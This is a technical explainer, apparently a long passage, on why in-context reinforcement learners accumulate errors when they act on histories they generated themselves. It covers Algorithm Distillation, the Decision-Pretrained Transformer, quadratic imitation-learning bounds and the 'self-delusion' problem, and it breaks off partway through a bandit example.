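# Compounding error when in-context learners act on histories they generated themselves

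## How in-context learners are trained on one set of histories and run on another

An in-context learner is a sequence model, usually a transformer (the type of neural network behind large language models), whose behaviour improves as its input, a record of observations, actions and rewards, grows, while its weights stay fixed. Researchers usually train it on records produced by another procedure, such as a conventional learning algorithm. Once the model is running, its own actions produce the record, and an early mistake stays there as input to later decisions. Researchers disagree about how much harm this does, why, and what would prevent it.

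### Tasks, policies and histories

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. An agent receives an observation, picks an action, and gets back a numerical reward and a new observation. A *task* determines what follows from each action and what earns reward. The agent picks actions using a *policy*, which assigns a probability to each available action given what the agent observes.

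*In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a small test environment called Dark Room. The agent starts in the middle of a 9 by 9 grid, and one square is the goal. The agent receives its own coordinates but not the goal's. It can move left, right, up or down, or stay still, and it earns a reward of 1 whenever it is at the goal. Each episode ends after 20 steps, and the agent returns to the middle while the goal stays in the same place. Each possible goal square is a separate task.

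A policy that takes only the current coordinates as input cannot do well in all of these tasks, because the coordinates don't show where the goal is. To tell the tasks apart, the agent needs its *history*, the sequence of observations, actions and rewards so far, including those from earlier episodes. If the agent has walked the whole top row without reward, the history rules out nine goals. Once the history contains a reward, it shows where the goal is, and from then on the agent can walk straight there in at most eight steps.

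Now suppose that the policy takes the whole history as its input. It can search while the history holds no reward and head for the goal once it does. Its scores then rise from episode to episode, although the rule itself never changes. Seen from outside, this is a learning algorithm. Laskin and colleagues use the word in exactly that sense: an algorithm is a policy conditioned on a long history,

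$$P: \mathcal{H} \cup \mathcal{O} \to \Delta(\mathcal{A}),$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of histories, $\mathcal{O}$ the set of observations and $\Delta(\mathcal{A})$ the set of probability distributions over actions. "Long" means long enough to span the updates by which an ordinary algorithm learns, which in practice means several episodes. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting rise in performance "in-context improvement".

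### Copying a learning algorithm

If an algorithm is a kind of policy, one can copy it like any other policy, by collecting examples of what it does and training a model to predict them. Laskin and colleagues named this Algorithm Distillation (AD).

The procedure begins with a source algorithm, which runs separately on many tasks. For the grid environments this was A3C, a standard method that adjusts a network's weights by gradient steps while many copies of the agent act in parallel. Each run starts with an agent that wanders and ends with one that goes to the goal. AD saves the whole run, clumsy beginnings included, as a learning history. A transformer then learns to predict every recorded action from what came before it, by minimising the negative log-likelihood

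$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \,\big|\, h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, o_t^{(n)}\big).$$

Here $n$ runs over the $N$ tasks and $t$ over the steps of a learning history, $h_{t-1}$ is the history up to the previous step, $o_t$ is the current observation, and $a_t$ is the action that the source algorithm took. The loss is small when the model, with weights $\theta$, gives $a_t$ a high probability, whether or not $a_t$ was a good action.

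Copying bad actions along with good ones can produce a learner because the source improves over the course of its history. To predict the source's next action well, the model has to infer from the preceding episodes how much the source has improved, then predict slightly better behaviour. Whole learning histories are too long for a transformer, so Laskin and colleagues trained on stretches of $c$ consecutive transitions, each consisting of an observation, its action and its reward. They chose $c$ large enough to cover several episodes and randomly masked some of the input to limit overfitting.

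Deployment is a loop:

1. Draw a new task and start with an empty context.
2. Feed the model the context and the current observation, and sample an action from the probabilities it puts out.
3. Carry out the action and append the new transition to the context.
4. If the context now holds more than $c$ transitions, drop the oldest. Go back to step 2.

The weights never change during this loop, and scores rose in the original experiments. But every action in the context now comes from the model itself, not from A3C as in training.

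### Predicting the best action instead

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a different recipe, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT). It gives up the idea of copying whoever filled the history. For each training example, some behaviour gathers a set of interactions $D$ in a randomly drawn task. The procedure then picks a query state $s_{\text{query}}$, which need not occur in $D$, and labels it with the action $a^*$ that is optimal there. It can do so because the task is no secret during training. The model minimises

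$$-\sum_{j} \log M_\theta\big(a^* \,\big|\, s_{\text{query}}, D_j\big),$$

where $D_j$ is the first $j$ transitions of $D$, so the same model practises answering from short histories and long ones.

Their version of Dark Room is a 10 by 10 grid with episodes of 100 steps. An agent moving uniformly at random generated 100,000 histories, 1,000 for each of the 100 possible goals. The model trained on the histories for 80 of those goals. The labels came from a fixed rule that moves the agent up or down until it is level with the goal, then left or right. The random agent never learned, so the model can learn how to use a history only from the labels.

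The set-up is simpler still in a bandit, a task with no grid to move around in and a handful of actions whose average rewards are unknown. In the version that Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) describe in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, a history is a list of action and reward pairs, the label is the action with the highest average reward, and the policy that collects the histories can be anything from random choice to a sophisticated algorithm.

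*Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) contrasts AD and DPT by distinguishing the actions in the training histories from the actions to predict. The two are the same in AD but come from different sources in DPT.

A DPT model can run offline, on a fixed history supplied to it, or online, where it starts with an empty history and adds its own episodes to the context. Only online use raises the problem of compounding error from self-generated histories. Online, the model explores by sampling its actions. When the history is empty, many goals are possible and their best actions differ, so the model spreads its predicted probabilities over several actions. Lee and colleagues proved, for a slightly modified training procedure, that a model that fits its training distribution exactly performs posterior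 sampling, which means it samples a task according to each task's probability given the history and acts optimally for that task. The proof assumes that the training histories come from a policy with no knowledge of the task beyond what the history shows.

### Where the two sets of histories part ways

Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, treat AD and DPT in one framework, which makes the mismatch easy to write down. Let $M$ be a task and $\mathsf{Alg}$ whatever chooses the actions. The probability of a history $D_T$ with states $s_t$, actions $a_t$ and rewards $r_t$ is

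$$\mathbb{P}^{\mathsf{Alg}}_{M}(D_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{T}_M(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\; \mathsf{Alg}(a_t \mid D_{t-1}, s_t)\; \mathbb{R}_M(r_t \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The first factor says how the task moves from state to state and the last how it pays out. Training histories follow this formula with $\mathsf{Alg}_0$, the procedure that gathered the data. Self-generated histories follow it with $\mathsf{Alg}_\theta$, the trained model. For one and the same task the outer factors agree, so they cancel when we divide one probability by the other:

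$$\frac{\mathbb{P}^{\mathsf{Alg}_\theta}_{M}(D_T)}{\mathbb{P}^{\mathsf{Alg}_0}_{M}(D_T)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\mathsf{Alg}_\theta(a_t \mid D_{t-1}, s_t)}{\mathsf{Alg}_0(a_t \mid D_{t-1}, s_t)}.$$

The mismatch between the histories arises entirely because the model picks the actions in use but not in the training data. Wang and colleagues conclude that a low training loss does not directly guarantee good performance in use, because the loss averages the model's errors over the training histories, while performance depends on its errors over the histories it generates itself. Those histories can't be collected before training because they depend on the model's final weights.

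The ratio can differ from 1 for two reasons, and only one applies to AD. AD's training targets are the recorded actions, so a perfect copy of the source would have $\mathsf{Alg}_\theta = \mathsf{Alg}_0$, and every term in the product would equal 1. Mismatch comes only from errors in the copy, which arise because the data are finite, the network may be too small, and the model uses only the last $c$ transitions, while the source could use its whole history.

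This result rests on an assumption in Lin and colleagues' definition of AD that the source's next action depends only on the recorded history. The A3C runs did not quite meet this assumption, because the parallel agents in a run share what they learn but Laskin and colleagues saved each agent's history separately. One agent could therefore start heading for a goal because of rewards that appear only in another agent's record. A model could predict such actions as well as the record allows and still not reproduce the source's histories when it runs alone.

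In DPT the mismatch remains even when the model fits its training data perfectly, because the ideal DPT learner is a posterior sampler and the training histories come from a different policy. Lin and colleagues measure the mismatch with a distribution ratio, which is the average, over histories that the ideal learner would generate, of the product above with the ideal learner in the numerator. For AD the ratio is exactly 1. For DPT, if the data-gathering policy picks uniformly among $A$ actions, each step multiplies the ratio by a factor between 1, when the ideal learner also picks uniformly, and $A$, when it is certain which action to take. Over $T$ steps the ratio can therefore reach $A^T$, which is about 95 trillion for five actions and 20 steps.

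In Dark Room, the random histories that Lee and colleagues used for training earned an average total reward of 1.1 per 100 steps. Given one such history offline, the trained DPT model earned 61.5 on goals it had never trained on. In online use, a successful episode like that goes into the context, so the model has to act on a history with many rewards after training on histories with about one each. This mismatch arises because the model has become good at the task, since a model that still moved at random would produce histories just like its training data.

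If the training data give every possible history some probability, and the model fits all of them exactly, it will act correctly whichever histories turn up. Poddar, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* that this kind of coverage, where the training histories include those met in deployment, is usually unattainable for DPT. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the horizon, which is the number of decisions in one deployment. The requirement looks mild for a five-armed bandit with short runs, but it can't be met for a robot with a camera, so the model has to generalise from the histories in its training data.

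### Older names for the problem

Much of this is familiar from imitation learning, the study of how to learn a skill from an expert's example. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) describes the standard method as training a model to predict the expert's actions from the observations the expert encountered. This is called *behaviour cloning*. AD is also behaviour cloning, but *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes it as imitating an algorithm rather than a policy.

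*Covariate shift* is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs between training and use, while the correct output for each input stays the same. Behaviour cloning produces this shift by itself. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that a small deviation takes the learner to states the expert rarely visited, where it is less accurate and so deviates further. If a car wobbles and then returns to the middle of its lane, a learner that sees only the current state has familiar input again. An in-context learner's input is a history, so the error stays in its input after it recovers, until the queue drops it.

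Language models are usually trained to predict each word of a reference text from the true words before it, a method called teacher forcing. When they generate text, they instead continue from words they produced themselves. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) shows that teacher forcing is equivalent to behaviour cloning under a particular choice of loss function. It also describes an active debate over how much exposure bias affects the generated text, and a similar question arises for in-context learners.

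A change of tasks is different from what these terms describe. Lee and colleagues list three ways in which deployment can differ from DPT's training, since the model may face other query states, other tasks, or contexts that it collected itself. Their Dark Room test on 20 held-out goals involves new tasks. So does a bandit experiment by Laskin and colleagues, in which odd-numbered arms were more likely to give reward 95 per cent of the time in training, and even-numbered arms in testing. In that experiment, the model would have met unusual histories even if the source algorithm had kept choosing every action.

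The same paper also has an example of the opposite case, a baseline model that Laskin and colleagues trained only on episodes from agents that had already mastered their tasks. Placed in Dark Room with an empty context, this model first had to search for the goal, which no agent in its training data did, and its scores stayed flat or fell. The survey by Moeini and colleagues reports similar drops for other methods that train on expert demonstrations and then receive poorer histories in use. One could separate the two kinds of change by letting the source algorithm fill the context on the test tasks. If a model does well with those contexts and badly with contexts it generates itself, its trouble comes from the change in histories. The topic here is only that trouble, with the distribution of tasks held fixed.

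There are three views of this mismatch between training and use. The first is that small errors compound, because each departure from the training histories makes the next error more likely, so total error grows faster than the number of steps. The second is that the model infers the wrong thing, because it treats its own past actions as evidence about the task, as if someone who knew the task had chosen them. The third is that imitating recorded histories is enough, provided the imitation is accurate or the training histories are broad.

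## The view that small errors compound because the histories drift

The idea that small errors compound comes from attempts to teach machines to drive. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau described a small neural network that steered a vehicle from camera images after training on a person's steering angles. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, illustrates the problem with a simpler case, a car in a video game. A linear predictor learned to turn the screen image into a steering angle. It did nearly as well on held-out images as on its training images, so it was not overfitting. Yet it failed three or four times a lap, and more training data did not fix this. Supervised learning assumes that a prediction has no effect on the next input. In the game, a steering error changed the next image and could take the car to the edge of the road, which few of the recorded images showed.

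### A bound that grows with the square of the horizon

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the damage grows at most with the square of the horizon. Their argument is about states, such as the position of a car, but it also works for an in-context learner if the whole history takes the place of the state. A quick way to derive the bound is to compare two runs on the same task with the same chance events, one where the target picks every action and one where the trained model does.

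Suppose the target picks exactly one action for each history, and its own actions produce the training histories, as in AD. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the model's action at step $t$ of a training history differs from the target's. The per-step error $\varepsilon$ is the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over the $T$ steps. Each step incurs a loss between 0 and 1.

Until the model first departs from the target, both runs contain the same history. The first departure therefore happens on a history of the kind the model trained on, and the probability that it has happened by step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$. From then on the model's history contains an action that the target would not have taken. No such history occurs in the training data, so the training loss is the same whatever the model does there, and we have to allow for the full cost of 1 at every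 remaining step. With $J$ for the expected total cost, this gives

$$J(\text{model}) - J(\text{target}) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\varepsilon_i \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{T}(T-i+1)\,\varepsilon_i \;\le\; \varepsilon T^2.$$

The error at step $i$ has weight $T-i+1$ because a departure there puts that step and all later ones at risk. If the error is the same at every step, the sum is $\varepsilon T(T+1)/2$, roughly half of $\varepsilon T^2$. The sum reaches $\varepsilon T^2$ for a model whose errors all fall at the very beginning. If each error affected only its own step, the total would be $\varepsilon T$.

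Most source algorithms randomise, so there is no single right action. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, proved the same $\varepsilon T^2$ bound for that case. They replace the probability of a wrong action with the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

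### A worked example

If a model acts for 100 steps with a per-step error rate of 0.01, and each error costs one step without affecting later steps, it loses 1 step per run on average.

Now suppose that the first error spoils everything from that step on. The first error falls at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and costs $T-t+1$ steps, so the expected cost is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;=\; T-\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\right)}{\varepsilon},$$

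which comes to about 37 steps. Rajaraman and colleagues use this sum as an informal explanation of the quadratic bound.

There are cases in between. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, reproduce a formula that Kääriäinen derived in 2006 for a model that learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, and then has to use its own. The expected number of mistakes is

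$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac{1}{2}.$$

The formula fits a chain of yes-or-no outputs in which an error flips every later output until another error flips them back. Because a later error can undo an earlier one, the total error is somewhat lower.

| Expected cost over 100 steps | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Each error costs only its own step | 1 | 0.1 |
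| Each slip lasts until the next slip | 28.7 | 4.7 |
| The first error spoils the rest of the run | 37.2 | 4.9 |
| Bound for equal errors, εT(T+1)/2 | 50.5 | 5.05 |
| Bound for any spread of errors, εT² | 100 | 10 |

The bound for equal errors is close to the truth when errors are rare but loose when they are common, because it adds up the chances of departure as if the same run could go wrong more than once. Growth is also quadratic only when errors are rare. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 steps raises the expected number of steps lost to spoiled runs from 4.9 to 18.8, nearly four times as many. Once almost every run contains an error, the number of steps lost can only approach $T$.

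The average loss comes from a small share of the runs. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, about 90 runs in 100 contain no error, and the others lose half their steps on average. A test of ten runs would therefore contain no errors more than a third of the time.

### Why a slip can outlast its effect on the task

The harm an error does depends on how long its effects last. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell measure this with a quantity $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner's error rate on its own runs is $\varepsilon$, the extra cost over $T$ decisions is at most $uT\varepsilon$. When the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to $T$. Bagnell suggests in a footnote that $T$ in the quadratic bound be read as the time over which a single mistake can propagate,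 which may be much shorter than the number of decisions.

By this standard, errors seem to do little harm in the usual test tasks for in-context learners. In Dark Room, once the agent has found the goal, a wrong move wastes at most two steps, one away and one back. In a bandit, the agent's choices don't change its state, so a bad choice directly reduces reward only on that step. Errors in a bandit can compound only through the record of them in the context.

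A slip stays in the context long after it has stopped affecting the task. If a model makes isolated slips at a rate of 0.01 per step and its context holds 100 transitions, a full context contains at least one slip 63 per cent of the time. A controller that sees only the current state and needs two steps to recover is off course about 2 per cent of the time. So even when slips don't cause further slips, the in-context learner spends most of its run on inputs that its target would not have produced. By the time a slip drops out of the context, the model has chosen 100 more actions with that slip in its input, and those actions are in the context too.

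AD models may be especially sensitive to this drift because they infer the source's skill from recent episodes. A few poor actions make those episodes look like the work of a less trained source, for which the correct prediction is more poor actions.

The same loop is stronger in language-model agents that compress their own records. *FoldAct* (2025) studies agents that search for information over many steps and summarize what they have done to save space. The summaries become part of the agent's later input, so the agent depends on its own account of events as well as on its own actions. Any update to the agent during training changes its summaries, which changes the observations it trains on next. *FoldAct* proposes an extra training term that encourages the agent to respond to the compressed context much as it would to the full record.

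Still, a mistake that stays in the context does not necessarily do harm. AD's training histories include the source algorithm's early, unskilled behavior, so an odd action is normal early in a run, though it may be unusual late in one. The mistake is also only one transition in a hundred, and the reward that follows it comes from the task, so it is still informative. Because mistakes persist in the context, in-context learners can have a long effective horizon, but its actual length depends on how the trained model responds to such a context.

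### The bound for in-context learners

The derivation above required the training histories to come from the target itself. Lin and colleagues removed that requirement. Their Theorem 6 compares the trained model with the ideal learner, the one that predicts the target action as well as the history allows. In AD the ideal learner is the source algorithm, and in DPT it is a posterior sampler. With $\mathsf{Alg}_*$ for the ideal learner and $\mathsf{Alg}_0$ for the procedure that produced the training histories, the distribution ratio from the previous section is

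$$\mathcal{R} \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{M,\;D_T\sim \mathsf{Alg}_*}\left[\,\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\mathsf{Alg}_*(a_t\mid D_{t-1},s_t)}{\mathsf{Alg}_0(a_t\mid D_{t-1},s_t)}\right].$$

Let $V$ be the expected total reward over $T$ steps, with each reward between −1 and 1. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\big|V(\text{model})-V(\text{ideal})\big| \;\le\; c\,T^2\sqrt{\mathcal{R}}\,\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}\,T/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{real}}}\right).$$

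The bracketed expression is the statistical error. It shrinks as the number of training histories $n$ grows, and it increases with $\mathcal{N}$, the number of noticeably different models the network could represent. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$ accounts for any mismatch between the best of those models and the ideal learner, and $c$ is a constant.

The proof shows where the factors in front of the bracket come from:

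1. Training makes the model's action probabilities close to the ideal learner's, on average over the training histories.
2. The proof then needs closeness on the histories that the ideal learner would generate. Reweighting one set of histories to stand for the other costs a factor of $\sqrt{\mathcal{R}}$.
3. Adding up the discrepancies over all the steps gives one factor of $T$.
4. To turn discrepancies into lost reward, the proof replaces the ideal learner with the model one step at a time. A changed action at any step could alter the total reward by an amount of order $T$, which gives the other factor.

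The last step, like the derivation for a deterministic target, lets a single departure affect the whole run. The proof allows for the worst case after a departure rather than examining what the model does on its own histories.

For AD $\mathcal{R}=1$, but the factor $T^2$ remains, because a faithful copy still makes some errors and in the proof any one of them can ruin the run. Lin and colleagues apply the theorem to a model that copies LinUCB, an algorithm for bandits whose rewards depend linearly on known features of each action. LinUCB's shortfall against the best possible choices grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. To keep the copying term that small, the number of training histories has to grow at least as fast as $T^3$, which means a million histories for a horizon of 100 steps, ignoring the constants and the size of the network.

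For DPT, $\mathcal{R}$ can grow exponentially with the horizon when the actions in the training data are chosen uniformly at random. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the training histories came from the posterior sampler instead, $\mathcal{R}$ would be at most $1/\alpha$ at any horizon.

Lin and colleagues tested this on a five-armed bandit with rewards of 0 or 1. They trained models to predict the best arm from histories that mixed posterior sampling with uniform choice, in four proportions from all uniform to all posterior sampling. The models did worse as the ratio rose, as the theorem would suggest. But the model trained only on uniform histories still did about as well as posterior sampling for about the first 30 steps. In the worst case the ratio after 30 steps would be $5^{30}$, or about $10^{21}$, and the bound would then allow any outcome, so the theorem was no use for predicting how much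 worse a model would do.

A related result for language models also separates the error rate from coverage. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) bounds failure on long tasks made of short steps using the error on single steps and a coverage factor, which accounts for the mismatch between the contexts in training and those in a full run. The paper also proves that no such bound can be independent of the horizon. In its counterexample, a model must build the list from 1 to $T$ by inserting one number at a time, after training on each single insertion equally often. A model that gets just one of the insertions wrong has an average error of $1/T$ but fails every complete run.

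### The same recursion in dialogue

A conversation is also a history that the model partly writes. In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study language models trained by reinforcement learning on fixed conversation logs. They call this static-context training, because the model is trained to write its next reply after earlier turns it didn't produce.

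They compare the trained policy with a reference policy, such as the one that produced the logs. Let $\Delta_t$ be the distance between the two policies' distributions of histories at turn $t$, and let $\varepsilon_t$ be the average distance between their replies on the reference policy's histories. Then

$$\Delta_{t+1}\le\Delta_t+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \Delta_0=0.$$

The next history consists of the old history, the model's reply and the user's answer. The reply can add at most $\varepsilon_t$ to the distance. The user's answer can't add anything, because the user responds to a given history in the same way whoever wrote it. Summing over a conversation of $H$ turns, with rewards of at most $R_{\max}$ in size, gives

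$$\big|J(\text{trained})-J(\text{reference})\big| \;\le\; R_{\max}\,\big(H\varepsilon_0+(H-1)\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_{H-1}\big),$$

where $J$ now stands for expected total reward. These are the same weights as before, and a constant $\varepsilon_i$ of 0.01 over 100 turns again gives 50.5 when $R_{\max}=1$.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues conclude that errors in static-context training compound quadratically, but the inequality only puts an upper limit on the difference in reward, and the limit is the same for gains as for losses. Reinforcement learning is supposed to make the model's replies different from the logged ones, and better, so a large $\varepsilon_i$ may reflect improvement.

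They prove the same kind of bound for a second mismatch, which appears when the model trains on live conversations with a simulated user. Any difference between the simulator's answers and a real user's accumulates over the turns in the same way.

The experiments used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open-weight model from Google, on two tasks. In the first, the model tutored a simulated student through hard mathematics problems, and the score was the percentage of correct final answers. In the second, it edited a document to suit a user's wishes, and the score was BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text. "Calibrated" in the table means that the simulated user had first learned from recorded conversations.

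| Training | Maths tutoring, % correct | Document editing, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Fixed logs | 85.0 | 33.8 |
| Live, plain simulator | 89.3 | 26.1 |
| Live, calibrated simulator | 91.5 | 34.6 |

In tutoring, the model scored more than four points higher when trained on histories it had helped to write than when trained on the fixed logs. In editing, the same change with a plain simulator left the model worse than before any training. With the calibrated simulator, the model scored 0.8 points higher than with the fixed logs, which is less than the spread between repeated runs.

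The calibrated simulator had an advantage in these tests because it learned from conversations in which a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, played the user, and the same model played the user in the final evaluation. Part of the gain may come from training with a close imitation of the test user.

The tutoring result is at best suggestive evidence of compounding. Conversations lasted at most seven rounds, and at that length the bound for equal errors is only four times the loss from isolated errors. The study compares final scores and doesn't measure drift from turn to turn or vary the length of the conversations, so it can't distinguish quadratic growth from linear.

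### When the worst case is real

All of these results are upper bounds. They rule out losses above a certain size, but a model that loses nothing would satisfy them all. The view also needs support from lower bounds, which show that losses of this size do occur and under what conditions.

Several exist for ordinary imitation learning. Ross and Bagnell constructed a problem in which the learner's expected cost is exactly

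$$(1-\varepsilon T)\,J(\text{expert})+\varepsilon T^2.$$

One can read this as a learner that goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon T$ and then incurs the maximum loss of 1 at all $T$ steps. The loss in Kääriäinen's sequence example also grows as $\varepsilon T^2$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. For tasks without a fixed end, where rewards are discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, the effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 when $\gamma=0.99$. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) gives an example in which the loss grows with the square of that horizon.

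These examples assume a learner with a given error rate and leave open whether a sensible training method would produce one. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in Ross and Bagnell's example, behaviour cloning makes no errors after a single demonstration.

Their own lower bound is harder to escape. For any learning method there is a task with $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, and an expert, for which the expected loss after $N$ demonstrations is at least of order

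$$\min\left\{T,\;\frac{|\mathcal{S}|\,T^2}{N}\right\}.$$

Behaviour cloning achieves this rate when the expert is deterministic, so in the worst case no method does fundamentally better. That includes methods such as DAgger, which query the expert for the right action in states that the learner reaches itself. The ratio $|\mathcal{S}|/N$ corresponds to $\varepsilon$, since it limits how often an expert run passes through a state that no demonstration covered.

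The result depends on the learner having no information about what the expert would do in uncovered states or where each action leads from them. The task is also arranged so that a wrong guess adds to the loss for the rest of the run. Rajaraman and colleagues show that a learner that knows how actions change the state can steer back towards familiar states, and they give a method whose loss grows at most as $T^{3/2}$.

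Ordinary imitation is a special case of the in-context problem, with a single task and a target that depends only on the current state, so bad cases exist for in-context learners too. But the counting argument gives no useful estimate for these learners. If the whole history is the state, $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of possible histories, which is far larger than any training set, and the expression above is simply $T$. This estimate implies that AD could not work, but it does, because a transformer responds to a history it hasn't seen much as it would to similar histories from training.

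How much this improves on the worst case depends on how far the error rate rises after a slip. In the example of 100 steps with $\varepsilon=0.01$, suppose that after its first error the model errs at a rate $p$ for the rest of the run, and each error costs one step. If $p$ is still 0.01, the expected cost is 1 step. If $p$ is 0.05, the cost is about 2.5 steps, and if it is 0.5, about 19. The cost reaches 37 steps only when $p$ is 1. For any fixed $p$ above $\varepsilon$, part of the cost grows with the square of the horizon while errors remain rare, but if $p$ is small, that part can be too small to matter.

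## The view that the learner mistakes its own actions for evidence

Suppose a self-driving car learns from recordings of people who had read the weather forecast. On icy days they drove slowly, even where the ice was invisible. A model that predicts their driving from the recordings can correctly learn that a car that has been going fast is not on ice. When the model drives, it has no forecast, so its own speed is no evidence about the road. But it still applies the rule, and keeps driving fast because it has been driving fast. This failure can occur even if the model predicts the human drivers perfectly. The example comes from *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022).

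*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term *self-delusion* for when a model takes one of its own past actions as evidence about a hidden fact that only the demonstrator knew.

### The prize-or-frog problem

Their smallest example has two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize. Write $\theta$ for the box that holds the prize, $a$ for the box opened, and $o$ for the outcome, which is $+1$ for the prize and $-1$ for the frog. Then

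$$P(\theta)=\tfrac12,\qquad P(a\mid\theta)=\begin{cases}1 & a=\theta\\ 0 & a\neq\theta\end{cases},\qquad o=+1 \text{ exactly when } a=\theta.$$

A model trains on records that include the expert's choices and their outcomes but not $\theta$. Before the expert moves, the model can do no better than give each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert has opened box 1, the prize must be there, so the model correctly predicts a prize with certainty.

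Now the model plays in the expert's place. It predicts each box with probability 1/2, so it picks one at random. If it picks box 1, it again predicts a prize with certainty, because a prize follows in every training record that starts with box 1, although the real chance is 1/2. The model would be just as certain after picking box 2.

The mistake is easiest to see in the formula for the posterior, the probability of each arrangement given the record so far. There are two versions:

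$$\underbrace{P(\theta\mid a,o)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,\boldsymbol{P(a\mid\theta)}\,P(o\mid\theta,a)}_{\text{conditioning on the action}}\qquad\underbrace{P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)}_{\text{treating it as an intervention}}$$

The sign $\propto$ means "in proportion to". Each formula gives a value for each arrangement, and dividing the values by their sum turns them into probabilities. The factor in bold, $P(a\mid\theta)$, appears only in the left-hand formula. It is the probability that the expert would choose $a$ if $\theta$ were true, which is good evidence about $\theta$ when the expert made the choice but irrelevant when the model did. The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$, from causal inference, marks an *intervention*, an action that someone set without using $\theta$. Before the box is opened, the left-hand formula gives a probability of 1 that the prize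 is in box 1, while the right-hand formula leaves that probability at 1/2.

The action still appears on the right, in $P(o\mid\theta,a)$, because we can infer little from an outcome without knowing which box it came from. An agent can learn from the effects of its actions, but not from having chosen them.

The correct formula depends on the causal order. If someone put the prize in whichever box the player had chosen, the choice would determine the prize's location, and conditioning would be correct. The records of choices and prizes would look the same in either order, so a model can't infer the order from them. Conventional reinforcement learning avoids the problem because it never assigns probabilities to the agent's own past actions. It treats them as values that were set, which is equivalent to using the right-hand formula.

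The example with a perfect expert also involves a second problem, a failure of coverage. If the model opens its box and finds a frog, the left-hand formula rules out both arrangements, because no expert record contains a frog. If the expert sometimes makes mistakes, every history has some probability in training, which separates the two problems.

### Three guesses without feedback

Let the expert be right 90 per cent of the time, and let the player point to a box several times before anyone opens one. After $n$ choices of box 1 and none of box 2, conditioning gives

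$$P(\theta=1\mid a_1=\dots=a_n=1)=\frac{0.9^n}{0.9^n+0.1^n}.$$

| Choices of box 1 so far | Belief in box 1, conditioning | Belief in box 1, intervening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9878 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9986 | 0.5 |

The right answer is 0.9986 if the expert made the three choices, but it is still 0.5 if the model made them, because the model's choices don't depend on where the prize is.

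The false belief also affects the model's next choice. With a belief of 0.9986, it predicts that the expert would choose box 1 again with probability 0.899, so it chooses box 1 with that probability itself. Its first three choices are all the same in 73 per cent of runs, compared with 25 per cent if it ignored its own guesses.

The expert's first three choices are also all the same in 73 per cent of runs. Averaged over the two arrangements, the model's sequences of choices have exactly the same distribution as the expert's. The model behaves like an expert told to favour a randomly chosen box, which is the wrong one in half of all runs.

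### Latching

Feedback gives the model real evidence, which competes with the false evidence from its own actions. Ortega and colleagues show this with a five-armed bandit in which the best arm gives a reward with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent.

When a single pull pays nothing, the lack of a reward should cut the odds that this arm is the best, compared with any other given arm, to a third of what they were. But conditioning on the pull also multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.1, or 6, because an expert would be six times as likely to pull the arm if it were the best. The odds therefore double, even though the pull paid nothing.

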